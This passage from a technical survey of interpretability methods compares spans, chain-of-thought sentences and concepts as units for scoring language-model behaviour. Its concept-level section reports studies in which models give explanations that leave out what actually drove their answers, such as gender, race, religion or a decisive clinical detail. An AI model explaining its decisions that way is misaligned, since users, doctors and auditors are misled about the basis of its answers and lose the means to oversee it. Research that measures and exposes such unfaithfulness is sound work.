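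There is also little evidence that larger spans give better scores because removing them leaves natural text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues filled the gaps with words that fitted the sentence and found no measurable benefit over leaving the gaps empty.

### Letting people set the spans

A parse tree reflects grammar, so its phrases may not match the facts a reader cares about. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users set the spans themselves. They can start with words, sentences or paragraphs and then select any stretch of text to score separately.

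In one example, GPT-4o-mini has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who won't eat raw meat. The restaurant's only dish is steak tartare, and the model correctly says no. Sentence scores identified the two relevant sentences but did not show whether the model had used the fact that there was only one dish. The user therefore made phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" separate units. Both got high scores, and the explanation's fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

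CafGa calculates fidelity from the deletion and insertion tests, which it plots as curves. The horizontal axis shows the percentage of words, not spans. Counting spans would favour large ones because removing one paragraph usually changes the output more than removing one word.

The sentence scores may still have been right despite the rise to 0.96. Smaller spans can isolate the decisive words, so fewer deletions can change the output. The user also chose the new borders after seeing the first scores, then measured fidelity on the same text. Trying many divisions and keeping the best could produce a high figure partly by luck.

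CafGa can require many model calls. It estimates Shapley values with the SHAP library, which by default uses at most $2n + 2{,}048$ altered texts for $n$ spans. For 12 spans the maximum is 2,072, and CafGa requests ten answers to each text, which would mean over 20,000 calls. The interactive version therefore uses fewer samples, depending on how long the user can wait.

Boyle and colleagues first had ten people, six with machine-learning experience and four without, use CafGa to create explanations. On a seven-point scale, the experienced users rated its ease of use 5.0 on average and the others rated it 3.0, but both groups found it helpful for understanding the model. Four experts then looked at ten sets of explanations and chose the most helpful one in each. They chose the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and Partition SHAP's 8%.

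The preference was strongest, at 75%, for questions that require combining several facts, where people can give each fact its own span. But there were only four judges, and they rated helpfulness, not faithfulness. People may prefer spans that match their own reasoning even when the model used something else.

### Signs that a border is in the wrong place

A border between spans can separate words whose effects depend on each other. The analyst can check for this by removing two neighbouring spans separately and then together. In the film example, if the border falls between "not" and "terrible", the separate scores are 4 and 2, but removing both words lowers the output by only 1. A large gap between the sum and the joint score suggests that the spans should be merged. Checking every pair of neighbouring sentences in a 12-sentence text takes only 11 extra calls. In the restaurant example,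 the menu and the customer's taste are too far apart to merge sensibly, so the analyst can report their joint score alongside the separate ones.

A span can also be so large that opposing effects within it cancel out. If one half of a sentence raises the output by 4 points and the other half lowers it by 4, the whole sentence may score zero. Boyle and colleagues criticise MExGen for this kind of risk, because it never splits sentences that score low in the first round. Also splitting a few low-scoring sentences, especially those with words such as "but" or "although", would reveal some of these cases.

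Repetition can cause a similar error. If two sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out can give both a score of zero. MExGen uses leave-one-out in its first round with larger models, so it could overlook both. Removing sentences with similar content together would reveal the error.

Length can affect the ranking too. A 30-word sentence with a score of 3 ranks above a five-word sentence with a score of 2, but the shorter sentence has four times the score per word. The total score shows which sentence affected the answer more, while the score per word shows where the influence is concentrated. An explanation with spans of very different lengths should give both.

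Finally, the analyst can move the borders of the top-ranked span by a few words and score it again. If its rank changes, the explanation should name the wider passage instead of the exact phrase. The analyst should also test hand-adjusted borders on new material, such as a paraphrase of the same text, because they may fit only the original wording.

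## Choosing tokens, sentences or steps in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens, and an analyst can divide it into tokens, sentences or longer steps. Unlike the sentences of a prompt, which are fixed before the model runs, each sentence of a chain of thought affects the sentences the model writes after it. If an analyst deletes one sentence from a finished chain, the later sentences still contain its results, even though the model might have written everything after that point differently if that sentence had been different.

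Explaining a chain of thought therefore means including the model's own words among the units that can be scored. The scores show how those words affected the answer, but not whether they accurately describe how the model reached it.

### Letting the model write a different sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model. They chose ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Another language model labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, computing, or expressing doubt, including backtracking with phrases like "Wait". Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and less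 likely than paragraphs to mix several steps. All their methods score sentences, so the results don't test whether sentences are a better unit than tokens or paragraphs.

A simple way to score a sentence is to make the model answer immediately before and after it, and compare the answers. When researchers did this 100 times at each position, sentences with computations changed the answers most. But this method underrates a plan that helps only 30 sentences later, because the model has to answer before carrying it out.

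Their main method, resampling, lets the model finish. For a sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations from just after it and 100 from just before it, in which the model wrote some other sentence $T$ instead. If $T$ means much the same as $S$, the comparison reveals little, so they kept only the continuations in which $T$ had a different meaning. The score is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

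$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\bigr]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model answers "19" in 90% of continuations with $S$ and 40% of those without it, and otherwise answers "20". The score is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. The score can't be negative, so a sentence that misleads the model can score as high as one that corrects it.

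When the reasoning was resampled, planning and expressing doubt mattered more than recalling facts and doing calculations. One likely reason is that a plan largely determines the calculations that follow. If a calculation is missing, the model will often do it anyway.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 needs only three, so the answer is 19. In one chain of reasoning, the model's chance of success fell over sentences 6 to 12 as it pursued 20, then rose sharply at sentence 13, when it began converting the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer did not reveal this turning point. Both tests used the sentence as the unit, so only the method determined whether computation or planning appeared more important.

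### How far the methods agree

Resampling needs no access to the model's internals. Bogdan and colleagues compared it with two methods that do.

The first uses attention, which a model computes in many parallel parts called heads. The researchers averaged the attention between tokens to get attention between sentences, and looked for heads that focused on a few sentences much earlier in the chain. The most focused heads tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, though the correlation was also fairly high for randomly chosen heads, at 0.45. The most focused heads attended most to sentences that expressed planning, doubt or checking, and little to sentences that carried out computation.

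Heavy attention to a sentence does not prove that the sentence had an effect, so the researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. This method targets direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences.

The methods agreed only weakly about individual sentences. The attention a sentence received had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling. Suppression and resampling had a correlation of 0.20 across pairs of sentences, and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. This correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 chains. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But with correlations this low, two analysts using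 different methods could easily name different sentences as the most important in the same chain.

Some of the disagreement is probably sampling error. With 100 continuations on each side, the standard error of a difference in success rates can reach 7 percentage points, and discarding continuations with similar sentences increases it. The researchers also acknowledge weaknesses in the internal methods. A sentence's position affects how much attention it receives, and blocking attention puts the model in a situation unlike its training.

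### Tracing influence through earlier text

Resampling also takes a lot of compute. A chain of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations at 100 per sentence. Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, works with the finished text instead. It uses an ordinary attribution method to score the direct influence of each earlier sentence on each later one. It then sets negative scores to zero, scales the scores for each sentence to add up to 1, and traces the influence back to the prompt.

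Suppose an answer gets 0.2 of its influence from prompt sentence A, none from prompt sentence B, and 0.8 from a sentence of reasoning. That sentence got 0.25 of its own influence from A and 0.75 from B. Counting only direct influence, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0. CAGE adds the indirect routes:

- A gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.
- B gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

B now ranks first. For a whole chain, if the matrix $A$ holds the direct influences, the total influence is:

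$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Each successive power of $A$ covers routes one link longer. Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and reported average improvements of up to 40% over counting direct influence alone.

CAGE scales the influences on each sentence to add up to 1, so the prompt always gets all the credit, even if the model made a random error halfway through its reasoning. It also sets negative scores to zero, which removes evidence that a sentence made the next one less likely. Because CAGE averages token scores within each sentence, one decisive number in a long sentence may count for little.

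#### Words against sentences in the same test

Conversations between a model, a user and software tools also involve indirect influence. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) describe an airline assistant that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution gives the most credit to the preceding turn, which only confirms the cancellation. Tokengeist repeats the attribution for each earlier assistant turn it finds, and so reaches the health reason the customer gave. With the two strongest attention-based scorers, repeating the attribution raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on the harder of two datasets.

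Tang and colleagues also compared word segments with sentence segments. The table shows which recovered the links between turns better and, where they report it, the difference in F1 (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1).

| Scoring method | ConFETTI dataset | TauBench dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | Sentences, by 0.16 | Sentences, by 0.13 |
| AT2, a trained weighting of attention | Sentences, by 0.11 | Mixed |
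| AttnTrace | Words | Words, by 0.07 |

Attention often concentrates on punctuation and common words. Tang and colleagues suggest that a single function word can dominate a short segment but has less influence in a full sentence. However, their average-attention formula adds up the attention within a segment, so long sentences may also score higher because of their length. AttnTrace runs the model on many random samples of the context. Smaller segments give it finer control over what each sample contains but make it much slower.

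The comparison used one model and ten conversations from each of two datasets, with 62 claims to trace in one and 60 in the other. Other language models supplied the links counted as correct, so the test measures agreement with their annotations rather than with what happened inside the model. It also used conversations rather than chains of thought. The result is still a useful warning, because changing only the scoring method changed which unit did better.

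### Correcting for length

The rule for combining token scores matters especially for reasoning steps, which vary greatly in length. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, cut chains wherever a new paragraph begins with a transition such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They apply Integrated Gradients to the probability of the correct answer and combine the scores of a segment's $N$ tokens as follows:

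$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum_n |\mathrm{IG}_n|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A segment's strength is based on absolute values because a failed attempt can lower the probability of the correct answer and still help the model find it. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the segment, is a compromise between a sum and a mean. Suppose a short segment has four tokens that score 0.5 each, and a long one has 100 tokens that score 0.1 each. The long segment has the higher sum (10 against 2) and the short one has the higher mean, but both have a strength of 1.

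That tie depends on where the segments end. If three more transitions split the long segment into four equal parts, each part would have a strength of 2.5/5 = 0.5, and the short segment would rank first. The model's use of "Wait" can therefore change the ranking even if every token score stays the same.

Wang and colleagues scored segments of reasoning by importance to find which are worth training on. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 30–40% of segments accounted for 80% of the total strength. Training only on the segments they judged important improved accuracy by up to 4.7% and shortened outputs by up to 18%, compared with training on full chains. This is good evidence that the scores are useful for training, but weaker evidence that they identify what caused a particular answer.

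Wang and colleagues reject forced answers because that method undervalues groundwork. They also reject leave-one-out, because later text still contains the removed segment's results. They argue that Integrated Gradients captures indirect influence as well as direct influence. It tracks influence through the activations at later tokens, but it keeps the later text fixed, so it can miss the kind of effect that resampling measures. They also checked their scores partly with forced answers, and that part of the check can't confirm that the scores capture the groundwork that forced answers undervalue.

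### Whether a step's credit depends on its wording

He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, argue for scoring whole steps. Let $V(h)$ be the model's chance of reaching the right answer if it continues from the text $h$. A token's credit is the change in $V$ when the model adds that token. If a step takes the text from $h_0$ to $h_m$ in $m$ tokens, the credits add up to:

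$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \bigl[V(h_j) - V(h_{j-1})\bigr] = V(h_m) - V(h_0)$$

When the credits of the tokens in a step are added together, the intermediate values cancel. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, its credit is 0.3. One tokenizer might divide this into credits of 0, 0.2 and 0.1, and another into 0.1 and 0.2. He and Li conclude that token credit depends on the wording and the tokenizer, while the credit of the step does not.

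The equation is correct, but it holds for any stretch of text, including half a sentence or two steps together, so it is no reason to prefer steps to other spans. It also assumes that both versions of a step start and end in equivalent states. But two token sequences that spell the same sentence are different inputs to the model, and Ayoobi and colleagues' experiments with brackets suggest that models may treat them differently.

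Rewording changes the input even more. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), a language model paraphrased chains of thought while preserving their content. Models that continued from the paraphrases solved fewer problems, apparently because the new wording left out expressions of doubt such as "wait". A paraphrase can therefore change $V$, and with it the step's credit.

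#### Who draws the borders

In He and Li's experiments, the prompt tells the model to organise its reasoning under the headings "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 99.6% of 1,024 responses, but Gemma-4-E2B-it in only 75.4%. For the other responses, the software looks for repeated headings such as "Analysis" and "Conclusion", and if it finds none, it treats the whole response as one step. The headings did not hurt Qwen's accuracy, which averaged 43.8% with them and 43.4% without. But what counts as a "step" depends partly on the prompt and the model's formatting habits.

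Changing where one reasoning step ends and the next begins can reverse a conclusion about whether part of the reasoning helped. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.5, falls to 0.2 after a wrong attempt and rises to 0.8 after a correction, and each step's credit is the change in that chance. If the attempt and the correction count as one step, that step gets a credit of 0.3. If they count as two, the attempt gets −0.3 and the correction gets 0.6. The total is the same, but only the two-step division shows that the model went wrong.

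#### The cost of scoring tokens

He and Li's better argument for steps is statistical. To find out whether a change of size $\Delta$ in the chance of success is positive or negative, with a probability of error of at most $\alpha$, it is enough to run this many continuations before and after the change:

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

Measuring a step that changes the chance of success by 0.1, with $\alpha$ at 5%, takes 738 continuations from each point. If ten tokens share that effect equally, each changes the chance by 0.01 and needs about 73,800 continuations from each point. But as He and Li acknowledge, a few tokens may account for most of the effect. If one wrong digit ruins a solution, its effect is as easy to measure as the whole step's, and a token score shows where the error is.

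Even step scores can be unreliable when they are estimated from a practical number of continuations. He and Li ran 128 continuations from each point for 30,000 steps, more than 11 million in all. With 128 continuations, the standard error of one step's credit can reach 0.06, nearly twice the average credit of 0.032 in successful solutions. Averages over thousands of steps are reliable, but ranking the steps of a single solution requires many more continuations from each point.

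### Reading a step's importance from activations

The text of a step may also be a poor guide to its importance, however the reasoning is divided. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten correct maths solutions as far as possible. They cut each solution at the point where the model could already give the answer, divided it into steps of roughly one sentence, and removed steps one by one until only a core remained. They left a step out only if the model still answered correctly in at least four out of five attempts and still gave the shortened text a fairly high probability.

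They removed steps in three different orders. One used gradients to estimate each step's influence on later steps, another used a ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text, and the last was random. A better order should leave a smaller core. The table shows the average core on HARP, a set of maths problems, as a percentage of the steps in the cut chain.

| Order of removal | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | OLMo 3 7B |
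|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| Random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| Gemini's ranking | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |

Gemini's ranking did worse than random removal for every model, both on this dataset and on a second one. A capable reader's judgment of which steps matter can therefore be a poor guide to which steps a model needs. Ranking by gradients gave the smallest core in nine of the ten comparisons, but never beat random removal by more than about four percentage points.

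The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a step's activations whether the step was in the core or among those that gradients had marked as removable at the start. The probes were right about 80% of the time or more, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, even with the full chain. A step's activations contain information only from that step and the text before it, so the probes could predict a step's importance before the model had written the steps that would use it.

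When the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model processed each step without the preceding text, accuracy on HARP fell from 82.5% to 57.3%.

The probes outperformed Gemini partly because they had labelled examples to learn from and Gemini had none. ModernBERT, a text model trained on the same labels, is a fairer comparison, but it also did worse than the probes, even when it could read the preceding steps. The labels came partly from gradients, which could make them easier to predict from activations. But the probes did about as well on labels from random removal, with accuracies between 75% and 83%.

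Nikankin and colleagues conclude that activations contain more information about a step's importance than tokens do. But a model computes its activations from the tokens, so the information must be recoverable from the text with the right processing. Their own results support this, since a probe trained on a different model's activations for the same chains predicted the labels just as well. Activations make the information easier to extract, but the unit being scored is still a step.

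The results also complicate the finding about planning and backtracking. Nikankin and colleagues tried to sort the core steps by function and found no clear pattern. They tested whether a model could answer from the steps that remained, while resampling tests whether the model would have taken a different route. A plan can determine the route and still be unnecessary for the answer once the calculations are written out.

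### When the model recovers from a changed step

Scoring a step by replacing it assumes that replacing an important step will change the answer. Von Recum and colleagues tested how often models recover from altered reasoning. They split chains of thought from nine open reasoning models into steps at blank lines and intervened at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Besides paraphrasing, they inserted random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, the start of reasoning about another topic, or a step written by a different model. The original model then continued eight times from each altered chain.

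In most cases the models recovered on nearly every problem, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more often, and early changes did more harm than late ones. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions could lengthen the reasoning by more than 200%. Expressions of doubt helped models recover, which fits the high scores for backtracking in *Thought Anchors*.

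Nikankin and colleagues similarly found that changing one step while keeping the rest of the chain rarely affected the answer. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it or altered its activations.

A low replacement score can mean either that the original step was irrelevant or that the model repaired the change. Suppose an analyst changes "5 × 4 = 20" to "5 × 4 = 25", and the model writes "Wait, that should be 20" and finishes correctly. The step scores zero because the model corrected the error, even though the answer depends on that product.

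The difficulty of the problem also affects the scores. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, which makes recovery more likely, while Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model often failed. If a model solves a problem no matter which sentence is changed, every sentence scores close to zero, so scores from easy and hard problems are not comparable. A sentence near the start may also score higher partly because early changes are harder to repair.

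An analyst can check a low score by reading the new continuations. If the missing fact or calculation keeps reappearing, the reasoning depended on it and the model produced it again. A sharp increase in length is another sign that the model restored the missing content. Sentences that state the same result need to be tested together, as do repeated facts in a prompt.

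## Using concepts as the unit

All the earlier units are stretches of text, but an important fact may be spread across several stretches. A job application can reveal that the applicant is a woman through a first name, a pronoun and the name of a sports club. A concept is a property, such as the applicant's gender, that people can name and a text can express in many ways. To score this concept, an analyst rewrites the application to make the applicant a man, changing nothing else, then runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs.

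### The causal effect of a concept

If $f(x)$ is the model's output for a text $x$, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the same text rewritten so that a concept changes from $c$ to $c'$, the causal effect of that change is:

$$\text{effect}(x, c \to c') = f(x_{c \to c'}) - f(x)$$

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, call this the individual causal concept effect, and its average over many texts the causal concept effect.

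Suppose a screening model gives the application a 60% chance of an interview, after deducting 10 percentage points because the application contains at least one sign that the applicant is a woman. The rewritten application has no such sign and gets 70%, so the effect is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Leave-one-out scores for words would miss this effect, because removing one of the three cues leaves two that still trigger the deduction, and each cue therefore scores zero.

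An effect can be visible in the individual scores but not in their average. If a model favours women by 10 points for nursing jobs and men by 10 points for engineering jobs, the average effect over an equal mix of the two is zero.

### Comparing the effects with a model's own explanation

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues used concept effects to check whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that drive its answers. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time and cited skills, traits and age. After they swapped the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender in either version.

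Their method turns this kind of check into a procedure:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as "the candidates' ages". It also sorts them into broad categories, such as identity and behaviour.
2. GPT-4o writes altered versions of the question. It either removes the information about one concept or replaces it, for example by swapping two people's genders.
3. The model under study answers each version 50 times and explains each answer.
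4. The researchers estimate each concept's causal effect from how the answers change.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and judges which concepts they cite as reasons.
6. The researchers compare the effects with the citations.

Because the answers are multiple-choice, step 4 measures the effect by comparing two probability distributions over the answers. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Bogdan and colleagues used for sentences of reasoning, and averages it over the altered versions. In the screening example, the effect would be 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.02. Again, the score can't be negative, so it doesn't show whom the model favours.

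If $\mathbf{CE}(x)$ lists the causal effects of all the concepts in a question, and $\mathbf{EE}(x)$ lists how often the explanations cite each one, then faithfulness is the correlation between the two lists:

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \text{PCC}\bigl(\mathbf{CE}(x), \mathbf{EE}(x)\bigr)$$

PCC is the Pearson correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects and negative when they tend to cite the wrong ones. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks who is generally incompetent. These are the results for GPT-4o:

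| Concept | Causal effect | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0% |
| The tasks they were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |

The correlation between these two columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because they estimate all the questions in a dataset together to reduce noise. They assume that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, which pulls an unusual concept's estimate towards the others.

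#### What the explanations left out

Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions from BBQ, a test for social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The average faithfulness scores were:

| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The uncertainty is too large to rank the models with confidence. On BBQ, the 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. But the method gives high scores where it should. On five BBQ questions that had a clear answer in the text, all three models scored 0.95.

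The individual concepts are more informative than the averages. In the bake sale question, all three models almost always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models said this was because the situation was ambiguous. When GPT-4o removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. The mention of wealth was therefore part of the reason they had declined to choose. Matton and colleagues suspect that this effect comes from safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers.

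Other explanations left out the influence of social bias. In a question about which of two people was trying to buy drugs, the two GPT models chose the person asking about prices more often when that person was a Black man than when that person was a White woman. Their explanations never mentioned race or gender. GPT-3.5's explanations left out this kind of bias more often than GPT-4o's did, even though GPT-3.5 had the higher faithfulness score.

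In a MedQA question about a patient with anorexia, the concept with the largest effect on Claude's answer was her mental state on arrival, "alert and oriented". It had an effect of 0.32, and removing it changed Claude's preferred treatment from cognitive behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. Claude's explanations never mentioned it, though they always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Her mental state may be a good medical reason for choosing a treatment, but a doctor reading the explanations would not know that the answer depended on it.

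### Building altered texts from a causal model

These results depend on GPT-4o's rewrites, so it matters whether rewriting recovers the true effects. To test that, researchers need texts for which they already know the effects. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt in *CEBaB*, paying people to edit restaurant reviews so that one of four concepts changed. They then judged explanation methods against the resulting change in a model's output. Many popular methods did no better than a simple baseline that compared reviews with different concept values.

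Toker and colleagues object that restaurant reviews are short and simple, and that a human edit is only a guess at how the text would have read if the concept had been different. For example, someone editing an interview with a nurse to make her ten years older may change only her age, but an older nurse would usually have more years of experience too.

LIBERTy therefore starts from a causal model, a set of equations that state how concepts depend on each other. In its interviews with nurses, age $A$ and length of service $T$ each have three levels, numbered 0 to 2, and are linked by this equation:

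$$T = \min\bigl(2, \max(0, \text{round}(0.8A + \varepsilon))\bigr)$$

The random term $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that affects a nurse's length of service. For a nurse aged 34 to 44, $A$ is 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, $T$ is 0.85, which rounds to 1 and means 10 to 19 years of service. To change her age to 46 to 55, the researchers set $A$ to 2 and keep $\varepsilon$ the same. $T$ is now 1.65, which rounds to 2 and means 20 to 25 years. GPT-4o then rewrites the interview from the new values, using the same outline and invented personal details so that the two texts tell a similar story.

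The researchers built three datasets in this way, with about 900 to 1,300 pairs of texts each. In the first, a model predicts whether a nurse will experience violence at work. The other tasks are diagnosing a disease from a forum post and rating a job applicant's personal statement. The texts average more than 300 words, and each causal model has at least eight concepts.

#### How the methods ranked

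Several of the methods that Toker and colleagues tested use matching, which avoids rewriting. To estimate the effect of a nurse's age, a matching method takes an interview, finds the three most similar existing interviews with a nurse of the other age, and compares the model's outputs. The methods differ in how they measure similarity. The table gives averages over five models. The first number is the distance between the estimated and true effects, and the second is how often a method put the effects of two changes in the right order.

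| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Right order (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general similarity of the texts | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Even the best method was far from perfect, and its average error understates how poorly it did on some models. It measures similarity with a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, trained on the same prediction task. The error was only 0.16 when the model to be explained was also a trained DeBERTa, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o rated job applicants, its three most influential concepts were work experience, education and race. The best matching method listed education, work experience and age, so someone using it to audit the model for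 racial bias would have missed the influence of race.

Rewriting, the approach Matton and colleagues rely on, got the order right only about half the time, although it had done better than matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that CEBaB rewards imitating human edits, which language models do well.

But the two benchmarks also measure different effects. In LIBERTy, the effect of age includes the effect of the extra years of service that come with it. This effect shows how a model's predictions differ between younger and older nurses. Testing whether the model would treat the same nurse differently at another age requires keeping her length of service the same. Rewriting's poor result is mainly evidence against using it to measure the first effect.

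Toker and colleagues told the rewriting model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which other concepts could change as a consequence. They describe this as the best of four instructions, but on job applications they report an error of 0.57 for it, compared with 0.54 when they told Gemini to keep every other concept fixed. Allowing Gemini to change length of service probably helps little when it doesn't have the equations.

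LIBERTy's own texts have weaknesses too. GPT-4o regenerates the whole text, so wording unrelated to the concept can change, and any such changes count as part of the "true" effect. Human readers could find or infer 94% of the intended concept values overall, but only 85% in the job applications.

### Other units called concepts

Some work that uses the term "concept" scores words instead. In *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) present ConceptX, which scores the words in a prompt that carry most of the meaning. It ignores words such as "the" and "of", and looks up the rest in ConceptNet, a large database of general knowledge, to check how many connections each has.

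ConceptX then estimates a score for each of these words, similar to a Shapley value, by deleting or replacing random sets of them. The main version replaces each selected word with a neutral one that keeps the sentence grammatical, while other versions delete the word or use its antonym. After each change, the model writes a new answer, and ConceptX measures how close the new answer's meaning is to a target. The target can be the original answer or an idea such as "woman", so an analyst can estimate which words pushed the answer towards that idea.

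ConceptX scores individual words, but only those in a restricted set. In the job application, it could score the applicant's name and the word "women's" separately, but it would leave out the pronoun and would never change every sign of her gender at once.

The main test of ConceptX on bias can't show this difference, because a single word expresses the whole concept. Amara and colleagues added "You are a woman" or "You are a man" to 240 instructions. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half of cases, while TokenSHAP, which scores every token, did so in fewer than 10%. Part of this advantage arises because ConceptX leaves out function words and so ranks the gender word against fewer others.

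Leaving out words such as "not" and "without", which ConceptX can't score, can weaken its results in other tasks. Amara and colleagues had each method choose the most important word in a film review, then removed that word and measured the change in predicted sentiment. For the Gemma 3 model, the average change was 0.333 with TokenSHAP and at most 0.297 with ConceptX, a difference they attribute to those missing words. For a Mistral model, the best version of ConceptX produced a slightly larger change than TokenSHAP, at 0.253 against 0.236.

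#### Whether extracted concepts help to predict a model

Other methods, including sparse autoencoders, extract concepts from a model's activations without a list written in advance. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such concepts help someone predict what a model will do. Because human trials on this scale would have been too expensive, a second language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, took the person's place. It received a description of the task and the most important concepts for each class, and in some versions it also saw examples of the first model's predictions. It then had to guess the first model's predictions for new texts shown without explanations.

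Non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of positive parts, was the best extraction method across more than 24,000 experimental settings. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Two older methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, did worse than giving no explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro also ranked non-negative matrix factorisation first when they took the reader's place.

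The explanations clearly helped only when Poché and colleagues hid the names of the classes, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini could apparently solve the task from the text and ignore the concepts. A person who knows what the classes mean might do the same. The rankings are a reason to try some extraction methods before others, but Poché and colleagues did not test people, so the rankings don't show that a human reader would benefit.

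Describing a concept by the five words that activated it most worked better than choosing a label from a list written by OpenAI's o1 model. On two of the four datasets, the labels did worse than giving no explanation.

### Missing concepts and faulty rewrites

A concept that nobody lists won't be varied in any rewrite, so it can't receive a score. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) therefore automates the listing. A language model reads 30 varied inputs, such as job applications, and suggests concepts that might affect a decision. The method then rewrites up to 2,500 inputs to vary the concepts in both directions, and tests whether decisions change more often one way than the other. It reports a hidden bias if the difference is statistically significant and the tested model cites the concept in no more than 30% of the responses where its decision changed.

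Across seven models and three tasks, this method found biases that earlier manual studies of the same tasks had not covered, such as a preference for applicants who speak Spanish. In loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. However, the model that proposes concepts is given the applications but not the decisions, so it suggests concepts that could plausibly matter and could easily miss an odd cue that no one would expect to affect a loan.

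In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) ask the model under study to propose the concepts. The model looks at examples from each of its predicted classes and lists properties that distinguish them. This may bring the list closer to the model's own categories. However, the models in *Walk the Talk?* failed to mention gender when it affected their answers, and a model could also leave gender off its list of concepts.

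Correlated concepts can distort the scores. If a rewriter removes an applicant's race but leaves the name, the model may infer race from the name, and the score for race comes out too low. Matton and colleagues consider this less of a problem when the rewriter replaces a concept instead of removing it, because a model given a new value has less need to guess. They also propose changing correlated concepts together.

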